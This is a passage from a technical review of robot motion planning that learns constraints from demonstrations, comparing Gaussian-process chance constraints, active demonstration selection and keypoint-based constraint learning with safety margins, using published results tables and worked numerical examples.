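*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2026) extends the method to cooperating robots. The controller stores joint states, which record where all the robots were at the same moment, because combining one robot's position from one run with another's from a different run could place both in the same spot.

Each robot has its own cost, so a plan that helps one may hurt another. The robots look for plans that are Nash equilibria, meaning no robot could lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. They also keep a backup plan that takes all of them to their goals. A new plan replaces the backup only if it raises no robot's remaining cost. Pustilnik and Borrelli prove that a safe plan is then always available and that no robot's cost rises from run to run. The robots have to store the backup because it may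 not be an equilibrium, so solving the game again might not find it.

The simulation has three vehicles that cross paths around an obstacle 12 metres long and 4 metres wide. The vehicles must stay 2 metres apart and share limits on speed and acceleration. If several plans are acceptable, the vehicles choose the one with the largest product of their three savings, a rule called Nash bargaining. The total cost fell from 5,833 on the initial run to 1,631 on run 5 and 1,549 on run 15. Minimising the sum of the costs at each step instead gave a slightly higher final total of 1,588, although one vehicle did better under that rule.

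The method assumes known constraints, an exact model and reliable communication, and it is too slow to run in real time. In the simulation, the solver may have to try 16 versions of the game for every stored state. With 100 stored states, it would have to solve up to 1,600 problems at each time step.

### A new start or goal

The hull of allowed states remains valid for any start and goal, provided the constraints stay the same. But it covers only states near the repeated task, so a new start may lie outside it. The classifier's failure limit does not transfer to other tasks, because it comes from counting failures on one task. A different task might pass through a part of the estimated safe region that is actually forbidden.

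With known constraints, a controller can use a new start if it can safely reach a stored state within its planning horizon. For starts farther away, *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) has the robot make short trips out of the stored region toward the desired start and back. In simulation, a point robot with 100 demonstrations from 25 units away learned within 20 runs to start from 70 units away. A seven-joint arm reached its new start within 16 runs. Neither robot broke a constraint. Without these trips, robots with the same number of demonstrations still couldn't do the task from the new starts after 30 runs.

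A new goal is harder to handle, because a stored state is useful only if its recorded path passes through that goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose goals that earlier runs had crossed, and for the point robot they enlarged the goal's radius from 1 to 7 so that more of the old runs would pass through it. The controller then succeeded immediately. For a goal that no run had crossed, the controller would have to build a new region outward from the goal until it met the old paths.

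ABC-LMPC was less reliable in the racing tests by Zang and colleagues, where it frequently crashed in simulation and never settled on a crash-free lap on grass. They think this is mainly because it follows the single best-scoring path it has sampled, so a small disturbance near the edge can push the car off the track.

Old runs are also useful when a new task has familiar parts in a different order. Vallon and Borrelli (2019), in *Task Decomposition for Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control*, cut stored runs into segments, check only whether one control step can connect the end of each segment to the next, and discard segments that don't connect. In one test, a robot arm practised ten times on each of five obstacle arrangements. Its first attempt at a sixth arrangement took under three seconds, 30% less than the first attempt by a controller that started from a simple path through the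 middle of the free space.

The segments are reusable because each obstacle's height limits are known and move with it. If the limits were unknown, the controller could guarantee a connection only inside the hull it had already learned. Going beyond that hull would require more risky runs or new demonstrations.

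## Constraints with graded uncertainty: setting the risk limit and asking for better demonstrations

A hull covers only the states between visited ones, and a union of boxes fits an irregular shape such as a tree poorly. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2022), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, assume no particular shape and give every state a probability of being allowed. There is then no border between certified and ambiguous states, so the designer has to choose a risk limit for every task.

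### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here the possible constraint functions g. A state is allowed if g is zero or less there. The value of g at a single state follows a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The values at several states follow a joint bell curve, which also describes how they vary together. Chou and colleagues use a version that favours smooth functions, in which nearby states have similar values. The length scale is the distance over which this similarity fades.

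Suppose a robot moves along a line and the learner knows only that the boundary is at 0, with forbidden ground to the right. In the process this means that g is 0 at that point and has a slope of, say, 1. Let the length scale be 1, and let g have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere before any data arrive. At a distance d to the left of the boundary, the standard formulas then give

mean = −d · exp(−d²/2), variance = 1 − (1 + d²) · exp(−d²).

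The probability that g is at most zero is 99.7% half a unit from the boundary, 88% at one unit, 61% at two and 51% at three. The ground that looks safest is therefore right beside the obstacle. Farther away, there is little evidence, so the process returns to the designer's starting assumption, which here gives a 50% chance of being safe. If the designer had assumed a mean of −1 instead of 0, distant ground would look 84% safe on the same evidence.

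### Finding the contacts

No sensor measures g, so Chou and colleagues get its values and slopes from the KKT conditions. For each moment of a demonstration, a linear program sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and checks whether the known constraints, such as the dynamics and control limits, are enough to satisfy the conditions. If they aren't, the path must be touching the unknown constraint at that moment, so g is zero there. In a test with a simulated car, this check correctly found no contact on a path that curved only because of the car's dynamics. But it can miss real contacts, such as those along a flat wall.

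A second linear program finds the direction in which the constraint pushes on the path, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Further checks discard any contact where a different direction would also fit. For the car, the discarded contacts were mostly moments just before or after it left the boundary, when braking or turning could also explain the motion. Solving all these programs takes half a second. The remaining contacts, on the order of a hundred, are the data for the Gaussian process.

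The KKT conditions can't determine how steep g is, because a steep slope with a small multiplier has the same effect as a gentle slope with a large one. Chou and colleagues accept this because the steepness doesn't change the direction of the boundary, but it does change the probabilities. In the example on a line, doubling only the slope raises the chance of safety at one unit from 88% to 99%. An error that scaled every slope equally would largely cancel when the learner fits the standard deviation, but the unknown factor can differ between contacts.

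States that the demonstrator crossed without contact affect the model only through a penalty during training, not as data points. The penalty applies if the mean of g plus a chosen number of standard deviations is above zero at one of these states. A bell curve never falls to zero, so even these states keep some probability of being forbidden, though the earlier methods would have certified them as safe.

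### A search that checks the whole path

The planner is a rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, which grows a tree of possible motions from the start. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random state, or sometimes the goal, and find the nearest state in the tree.
2. Simulate the robot's dynamics from there towards the picked state to get a new state.
3. List all K states on the branch from the start to the new state, and calculate the mean of g at each and the covariance between every pair.
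4. Calculate the probability that g is at most zero at all K states.
5. Keep the new state only if this probability is at least 1 − ε.
6. If the new state is close enough to the goal, return the branch as the plan.

Step 4 integrates a K-dimensional bell curve over the region where every value is zero or less, which existing software does efficiently. In the example on a line, the states at one and two units have an 88% and a 61% chance of being allowed. The chance that both are allowed is about 60%, higher than the 54% obtained by multiplying, because the two values of g tend to be high or low together. On a long path the difference can be much larger, as it was for the ceiling route.

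Adding a state can never make a branch safer, so once a branch falls below the limit, the planner can reject it without losing any acceptable path. But each state in the tree has only one branch leading to it. If that branch uses most of the permitted risk to reach a doorway, the planner may need many more samples to find a safer approach that can pass through the doorway within the limit.

As published, the search returns the first acceptable path and does not minimise any cost. It has no stopping rule, so it runs forever if no path meets the limit. The payload planner, which calculated its probabilities over a bounded family of constraints, could instead look for the smallest ε that allowed a plan.

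### The planning tests

Chou and colleagues planned for three simulated robots, always requiring a safety probability of at least 90%.

| Robot | Hidden constraint | Demonstrations | Plans reported | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on hilly ground | Maximum elevation, on an unknown map | 9 | 5, all safe | 3 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Tree made of three ellipsoids | 25 | 6, all safe | 90 seconds |
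| Three-joint arm in a plane | Obstacle, learned in joint angles | 50 | 2 illustrated | 2 minutes |

Evaluating the Gaussian process and integrating the bell curve took most of the planning time. Chou and colleagues suggest integrating less often. They don't report a success rate or the number of failed searches, and they tested only one risk limit.

They compared their method with the union-of-boxes method from their 2020 paper on cost uncertainty and with a neural network trained on the same contacts and slopes. The comparison covered only how accurately each method recovered the constraint. The table also includes a fourth task, a quadrotor near two box-shaped obstacles. Each cell gives the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, then the percentage wrongly marked unsafe. The Gaussian process marks a state safe if the mean of g plus a margin of 0, 1 or 2.33 standard deviations is at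 most zero.

| Task | Process, no margin | Process, margin 1 | Process, margin 2.33 | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 58.8 | 0.04 / 66.3 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 81.1 | 0.14 / 87.2 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.06 / 11.1 | 0 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
| Arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 57.3 | 0.003 / 73.5 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

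When the obstacles were known to be two boxes, the box method recovered them exactly. On the other tasks, it had the wrong shapes and too little time. Chou and colleagues stopped it after one hour on the car, two on the tree and six on the arm, because its optimisation gets exponentially harder as the number of boxes grows. These results favour the box method when the obstacle's shape is known and the Gaussian process when it is not.

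Without a margin, many of the Gaussian process's errors lie deep inside obstacles, where they matter little to a planner that avoids the obstacles' outer layer.

### How much the risk limit changes

The margins are the closest thing in the paper to a comparison of risk limits. A margin of 1 accepts states with at least an 84% chance of being allowed, and a margin of 2.33 requires 99%. The planner's test is stricter than a margin for the same probability, because it applies to the whole path. Under a 10% limit, every state on the path must have at least a 90% chance of being allowed. The planner therefore rejects everything that a margin of 1 rejects, including the 58.8% of states on the car's map that were actually allowed.

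For the car, nearly all of this loss comes with the first standard deviation, and going from one to 2.33 standard deviations raises the loss only to 66.3%. Most of what is lost therefore has between a 50% and an 84% chance of being allowed, so moving the risk limit between 1% and 16% would recover little of it. The choice of limit matters more for the tree, where lowering the limit from 16% to 1% raises the loss from 11.1% to 37.8%.

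Chou and colleagues see some benefit in this caution because it keeps plans near the demonstrations and away from obstacles that the demonstrations did not reveal. They also list it as a limitation because it may restrict the robot needlessly.

A stricter limit can also push a path towards the obstacle. In the example on a line, the states with at least a 90% chance of being allowed extend 0.94 units from the boundary. With a 1% limit they extend only 0.57 units, and with a 0.1% limit only 0.44. The planner would respond to a demand for more safety by hugging the wall, which is a poor choice for a robot that steers imperfectly. (The method assumes exact dynamics, so its probabilities leave out steering errors.)

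Setting ε = 0 leaves no useful set of states to plan through, because at almost every state some function that fits the data exceeds zero. The only exceptions are the contact points. This model therefore has no equivalent of the certified-safe region in Chou and colleagues' uncertainty-aware paper. A designer can set the confidence level at 99% or 99.99%, but no such level produces a certified-safe region, so a planner that required certification could not plan any task.

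### What a 90% chance of safety means here

The 90% probability is correct if the true constraint is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process, as Chou and colleagues assume, but obstacles such as trees and shelves are not generated that way. The process gives more weight to smooth functions, so it produced ripples around the corners of the two boxes. The probability also depends on the length scale and other settings chosen in training, which the planner treats as known.

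The box test suggests that the error rate can be higher than the margin implies. At a margin of 2.33, each state marked safe should have less than a 1% chance of being forbidden, and many should have far less. If the published percentages are shares of all the tested states, at most 12.8% of states were marked safe and 0.14% were wrongly marked safe, so at least 1.1% of the states marked safe were forbidden. The excess is small, and errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together, so one obstacle isn't enough to establish whether the risk is generally higher than predicted. The same calculation for the car's map gives a lower bound of only about 0.1%.

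The planning tests are weaker evidence. If each of the 11 car and quadrotor plans had an independent 90% chance of being safe, all 11 would be safe 31% of the time. With an 80% chance, all 11 would still be safe 9% of the time. The plans weren't actually independent, because they shared just two true constraints. As with the payload planner, a proper test would need many different obstacles, each with its own demonstrations.

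The 90% is a degree of belief about one fixed constraint, as is the payload planner's risk figure. The failure level in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* is instead an average over many planning problems.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If uncertainty makes the planner cautious, one remedy is to ask for demonstrations where the uncertainty is greatest. Qiu and colleagues do this in their paper on active constraint learning, posted in December 2025 and published in the proceedings of a June 2026 conference. Their learner picks a start and a goal, and the demonstrator supplies the best path between them.

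Ideally, the learner would choose the pair whose demonstration touches the boundary at the most uncertain points, but predicting where it will touch requires knowing the constraint. Qiu and colleagues therefore draw several plausible constraint functions from the fitted Gaussian process and treat each in turn as true. On each function's boundary, they find the point where the process has the highest variance.

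The learner then places a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should press against that point. If the obstacle bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. To find them, the learner moves a short distance into the supposed obstacle, finds the direction in which the obstacle extends farthest across the slope, and searches both ways along that direction for the nearest acceptable states. If the boundary curves inwards, the learner searches along the slope. Because the boundary's shape is uncertain, the learner uses both methods and requests two demonstrations for each plausible constraint. By default, it makes two rounds of requests.

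In the room with the unknown top edge, suppose one plausible constraint puts the top at y = 5. The uncertain point might be the middle of that edge, at (5, 5). The learner would ask for a path from just left of the box to just right of it, at a height slightly below 5. If the top is near 5, the demonstrator has to climb over it, and the contacts reveal its height. If the top is at 3, the demonstrator goes straight across. A learner that assumes a box would then rule out any top higher than that path, but the Gaussian process would gain no data point because the path touches nothing.

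The start or goal of a requested demonstration may be forbidden. Qiu and colleagues require each to be allowed under the plausible constraint being considered, but under the full Gaussian process each usually needs only a 55% chance of being allowed, and one of the two endpoints in the inward-curving case needs only 30%. A human demonstrator could refuse such a request, but the published algorithm has no step for using the information that a refusal would provide.

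### Chosen tasks against random ones

The baseline uses starts and goals chosen at random. Qiu and colleagues sampled states (27,000 for the quadrotor and 2,500 for each of the others) and had each learner classify them. The table gives the percentage each learner misclassified.

| Demonstrator | Obstacle | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (a simple vehicle model) | Curved, first shape | 0.04 | 2.12 |
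| Unicycle | Curved, second shape | 0 | 0.88 |
| Unicycle | Curved, third shape | 0.44 | 5.08 |
| Quadrotor | Hourglass | 0.81 | 5.77 |
| Point in a plane | Curved, first shape | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Point in a plane | Curved, second shape | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| Point in a plane | Curved, third shape | 0.44 | 3.48 |
| Point in a plane | Rectangle | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| Point in space | Three merged ellipsoids | 0.86 | 2.76 |

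Choosing the tasks helped every time. On the unicycle's first obstacle, it cut the number of misclassified states from 53 to 1. With random tasks, the remaining errors were mostly near the obstacles' edges, where a path around an obstacle needs accuracy. The improvement was smallest for the rectangle, probably because a shortest path can follow a flat side without the KKT conditions indicating contact, so even a well-chosen task reveals little about the sides.

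Qiu and colleagues report one pair of figures for each test and no spread across repeated runs with different random choices, so some of the gaps may be partly due to chance. They show the results for a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on hardware, only as pictures, because they found it hard to sample a seven-dimensional space well enough to report an accuracy.

### Whether better demonstrations end the conflict

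Qiu and colleagues measured how accurately they recovered the constraint but did not use it to plan new paths. An accurate constraint may still be of little use to a planner. In the 2022 results, the Gaussian process got only about 2% of the car's map wrong without a margin, but a margin of one standard deviation put well over half the map off limits. A 99.96% accurate learner could leave a cautious planner plenty of room or very little, depending on the remaining variance, which Qiu and colleagues don't report.

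Chosen demonstrations should reduce the variance near the boundary, where they make contact, but they help much less in open space. Suppose the robot on a line is in a corridor four units wide, and the learner knows the position and slope of both walls exactly. Under the same settings as before, the middle of the corridor has only about a 72% chance of being allowed. There are no other walls to touch, so further demonstrations add no new contacts, and a planner with a 10% risk limit still can't cross the middle. A longer length scale or a lower starting mean would fix this, and training on paths through the middle might select one of these settings, but the extra confidence would then come from the model's settings and not from new contacts.

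With a bounded family, a well-chosen demonstration can end the conflict. In the room with the unknown top edge, one optimal demonstration that touches the top would determine t, and the certified planner could then use every allowed state. With a Gaussian process, more contacts let the planner meet a given risk limit on more tasks, but they never reduce the risk to zero, and a stricter limit brings the conflict back. The bounded family allows certainty, but only if the family is correct, as the collision at the rack showed.

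The selection rule also does not depend on the robot's next task. It selects the most uncertain point on the whole boundary, which may be on the far side of an obstacle that the robot will never go around. A rule built for planning might first find the ambiguous regions between the start and the goal, then request a demonstration there.

Researchers could measure how much active learning helps a planner by giving two learners the same number of demonstrations, one set chosen by active learning and the other at random, and planning the same new tasks from both at several values of ε. They would count the plans found and the violations. Neither paper includes this comparison. The October 2026 work on keypoints by Qiu and colleagues tests planning with a learned constraint, but it replaces the Gaussian process with a set of distance and angle thresholds.

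## Constraints learned from video, with safety margins in place of a certified region

The methods so far need a list of numbers that describes the robot's state, but there is no obvious list for a rope, and a video doesn't include one. Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tracks a few points on the objects in a video and uses their positions as the state. It plans new motions with a single estimate of the constraint, widened by margins for error.

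### From video to distance and tilt limits

The camera records colour and depth. Existing vision models outline each object in the first frame, pick distinctive points on it and follow them through the video. The depth readings give the 3D positions of these points. The state includes these positions and the centre of each outline. A neural network learns from the demonstrations how the controls change the state.

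The learner considers two main kinds of limit. A distance limit keeps a tracked point p at least √ρ away from an object's centre c:

ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0.

A tilt limit uses two points on one object, such as the top and bottom of a cup. If the line between them makes an angle α with the vertical, the limit is

cos² α ≥ σ.

For a tilt of at most 30 degrees, σ is 0.75. (An upside-down cup would also pass, but the cup can't get there without tipping past 30 degrees on the way.)

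The learner assumes that the demonstrator moved the points as little as the limits allowed, and it chooses the ρ and σ that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. It then discards any candidate limit that no demonstration reached, or that could be loosened without worsening the fit to the demonstrations. Learning took 2 to 6 seconds in the reported tasks.

### One set of limits instead of all consistent ones

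For a single distance limit, KCL can give the same answer as a certified planner. Suppose the demonstrators never came closer than 0.38 metres to an obstacle's centre. The demonstrations are consistent with any limit up to 0.38 metres, so a certified planner has to stay at least that far away. KCL also returns 0.38 metres if it infers that the limit shaped the path, because a limit can shape a path only where the path reaches it.

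KCL and a certified planner differ over objects that no demonstrator came near. If every demonstration stayed at least 2 metres from a lamp, any minimum distance up to 2 metres fits the data, and a certified planner with no other information has to stay the full 2 metres away. KCL discards the candidate constraint, so its planner is free to drive through the lamp. KCL therefore restricts the planner only around obstacles that the demonstrators had to avoid. This leaves the planner much more room, whereas a certified planner that kept its distance from every object in a house would often find no plan.

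In a knot-tying test, Qiu and colleagues gave the learner three possible sequences of stages, each with its own limits. The learner picked the right one, but that sequence's mismatch with the optimality conditions was only about 1% smaller than the others' (5.206 × 10⁻⁵, against 5.24 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.27 × 10⁻⁵). A learner that kept every explanation that fitted about equally well would have kept all three.

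### Margins for learning errors and for drift

The first margin covers errors in the learned limit. For one distance limit, Qiu and colleagues prove that the error in ρ is at most

2dr + r² + κεν.

Here d is the measured distance at the point of contact, and r is the sum of the largest possible errors in the positions of the tracked point and the centre. The last term accounts for errors in the learned dynamics, where ε bounds the error in their derivatives, ν bounds the size of the multipliers, and κ measures how sensitive ρ is to such errors.

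They illustrate this with two robot arms that pull a rope past an obstacle. They disturbed the tracked point and the obstacle's centre by up to 5 millimetres each, so r is 0.01 metres. The learned clearance √ρ was then 0.3803 metres, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The perception term is 2 × 0.3803 × 0.01 + 0.01², or 0.00771 m².
- The dynamics term is 0.10 × 0.02 × 1.0, or 0.002 m².
- Adding both to ρ = 0.14461 m² gives 0.15432 m², so the required clearance rises to 0.3928 metres.

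The clearance grows by 12.5 millimetres. Ten of these are the sum of the two 5-millimetre perception errors. The other 2.5 come from the dynamics term, for which Qiu and colleagues chose illustrative values because they didn't know the real ones. The disturbance had changed the learned clearance by only 1.3 millimetres.

The proof compares the learned limit with the one the same learner would recover from perfect data, which may differ from the true limit. In the main simulated rope test, the learned clearance was off by 3.2 centimetres, more than twice this margin. The paper doesn't give the direction of the error. The proof also assumes that errors don't change which limits the demonstrations touch, so the margin can't protect against a limit the learner missed completely. In the room with the unknown top edge, an estimate of t = 4 with a margin of 0.1 would protect the robot up to a height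 of 4.1, although the data fit a top edge at any height up to 7.

Noise probably makes the learned clearance too small. The clearance has to allow every recorded position, so it can't exceed the smallest measured distance, and random errors tend to lower that distance. In a test with the car, noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per coordinate caused a typical clearance error of about 1.5 centimetres, and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres caused an error of about 7.4 centimetres.

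The second margin covers drift while the robot carries out the plan. The learned dynamics are slightly wrong at every step, and the errors build up. If each step adds up to 2 millimetres of error, the rope could be 60 millimetres off course after 30 steps. A feedback controller that removed half of the existing error at each step would keep the total below 4 millimetres. KCL plans the motion together with a feedback controller and calculates the worst-case drift r_t at each time t. The planned distance from the obstacle must then be at least 0.3928 + r_t metres.

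The bound on the one-step errors comes from data kept out of training. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) tested this procedure on simulated vehicles. In one test, a car had to cross ground that was missing from its training data. A controller without margins failed in 2 of 10 runs, while the controller with margins failed in none. With a quadrotor, the controller with margins succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, against 4 of 10 without them. Fewer calibration points gave wider margins, which made the car more cautious.

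Their guarantee weakens each time the robot replans, because the small chances of error add up. They set the chance of an error at 0.1/15 per step, which gives a 15-step plan at least a 90% chance of staying safe, before a correction for unfamiliar states. The guaranteed chance falls to 67% after 50 rounds of replanning and to zero after 150. The real chance of staying safe may be much higher.

### Planning results

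Qiu and colleagues compared KCL with three other methods that use tracked points:

- K-VIL, by Gao, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *K-VIL*, imitates the motion of points in demonstration videos.
- ReKep, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, has a vision-language model write the constraints as short programs, based on an image and an instruction.
- MBIRL, from *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (2020), learns a cost and no hard limits.

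The simulated car and arm had 1,000 trials per method, and the rope had 100. The arm carried a cup that it could tilt by at most 30 degrees.

| Task | Method | Kept the learned limit | Avoided the obstacle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | KCL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car | K-VIL | 18.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Car | ReKep | 0% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Car | MBIRL | 0% | 7.0% | 100% |
| Arm | KCL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
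| Arm | K-VIL | 63.5% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Arm | ReKep | 64.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Arm | MBIRL | 0.3% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Rope | KCL | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Rope | ReKep | 19% | 24% | 100% |
| Rope | MBIRL | 38% | 82% | 0% |

K-VIL is missing from the rope task because it handles only rigid objects. On real robots, KCL succeeded on all three measures in every run. There were six runs for the rope and five each for the car, the arm, pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf. The last two tasks used videos of a person as demonstrations. These runs show that KCL can work on real robots, but there are too few to show how reliably. The 1,000 simulated trials are much stronger evidence, at least for tasks like the ones tested.

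### Learned clearance and physical safety

In at least 81% of K-VIL's car trials, the car avoided the obstacle but came closer to it than the learned limit allowed.

K-VIL represents a motion as a straight line from start to goal plus a learned shape, and for a new task it moves the endpoints and keeps the shape. This representation doesn't set a minimum distance from obstacles. An efficient demonstrator moves right along the limit, so a copy that crosses it even slightly counts as a violation. Crossing by a millimetre counts as much as crossing by ten centimetres, and the paper doesn't report how deep the violations were.

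The learned limit may also be stricter than physical safety requires. It is a circle around the obstacle's centre, but a square box 0.8 metres wide has corners 0.57 metres from its centre and sides only 0.4 metres away. A circle that clears the corners therefore also forbids a strip up to 17 centimetres wide along each side. The demonstrator may also have kept extra distance out of caution. Slow turning or braking need not make the limit stricter, even though Qadri and colleagues note that a learned constraint matches the real obstacle only if the demonstrator can turn or stop almost instantly. KCL's distance limits ignore speed and heading, so even a clumsy car can reveal the obstacle's edge by passing close alongside it.

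Whether K-VIL's violations matter depends on why the demonstrator kept the distance. K-VIL did nearly as well as KCL if the robot only has to avoid hitting a box, but it failed in most trials if the obstacle is a person who doesn't want a robot within half a metre.

KCL's planner enforces the same learned limit that the first measure checks, so its perfect score mainly shows that the robot followed its plans. The other methods never received that limit, which makes obstacle avoidance, the second measure, a fairer comparison. KCL beats K-VIL there by only 0.3 percentage points for the car and 2.9 for the arm.

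The learned limit for the rope was sometimes too weak. KCL stayed within it in 95 trials but avoided the obstacle in only 92, so in at least three trials the rope stayed within the limit and still hit the obstacle. This may be because the limits apply only to tracked points, and the rope between them can also touch something. The 3.2-centimetre error in the learned clearance could also have contributed.

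### Open workspaces and narrow passages

KCL reached the goal in every trial, but this doesn't show that its margins have no drawbacks. The car, arm and rope tasks each had one obstacle, apparently with plenty of room around it, and making an obstacle slightly larger in open space makes the path only slightly longer. Suppose a point has to travel 4 metres and an obstacle is centred halfway along the straight route. Increasing the required clearance from 0.3803 to 0.3928 metres lengthens the shortest path by only about 5 millimetres, to about 4.077 metres.

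Suppose the only way to the goal runs between two such obstacles, with their centres 0.77 metres apart. For the point to pass, the centres must be at least 0.761 metres apart with the original clearance and 0.786 metres with the wider one. The wider margin, which added 5 millimetres to the path in the open, makes this task impossible even before the planner allows for drift.

None of the reported planning tests appears to have forced the robot through such a gap. Qiu and colleagues report neither path lengths nor a comparison of planning with and without the margins, so their results don't show how much the margins lengthened the plans. KCL penalizes distance from the goal but doesn't require the plan to reach it, so a planner facing a closed gap could still return a motion that stops in front of it. *Reaching the goal* is therefore the right measure, but only on a task where the margins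 could block the way. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* requires the plan to reach the goal, and shrinks the goal region by the same radius that it adds to the obstacles. If that radius is larger than the goal region, no plan exists, even without obstacles.

Other work from 2026 shows the drawbacks of margins in tighter spaces. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes a robot that balances on a ball among obstacles that turn unpredictably. Enlarging the predicted obstacles reduced the number of runs with a collision from 7 of 30 to none, but the robot took wider detours. Its median clearance was 28 centimetres, compared with 13 for a planner that knew where the obstacles would go. In *SANDO* (2026), the margin grows with the highest speed the designer thinks an obstacle might reach. As that assumed speed rises, the free corridors shrink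 until the planner can't find a trajectory.

One remedy is to vary the margin. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose paths with a margin that shrinks in tight corridors, but never below 10 centimetres. The system reached the goal in 235 of 300 simulated indoor tasks, compared with 213 for a planner with a fixed margin, although the two also differed in other ways.

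*PA-SaR* (2026) compares three controllers for search-and-rescue robots: one without margins, one with a fixed margin, and one that adapts its margin to what the robot has observed. In one run, the adaptive controller kept the robot beside a narrow passage until repeated observations raised its confidence estimate enough to enter, while the fixed margin ruled the passage out. The fixed margin kept the robots farthest from hazards, but they completed substantially fewer missions. The odds of a collision under the controller without margins were about 3.5 times higher on missions where the adaptive controller ran out of time. The fixed-margin controller's timeouts showed no such link, so they were a poor indicator of which missions were dangerous.
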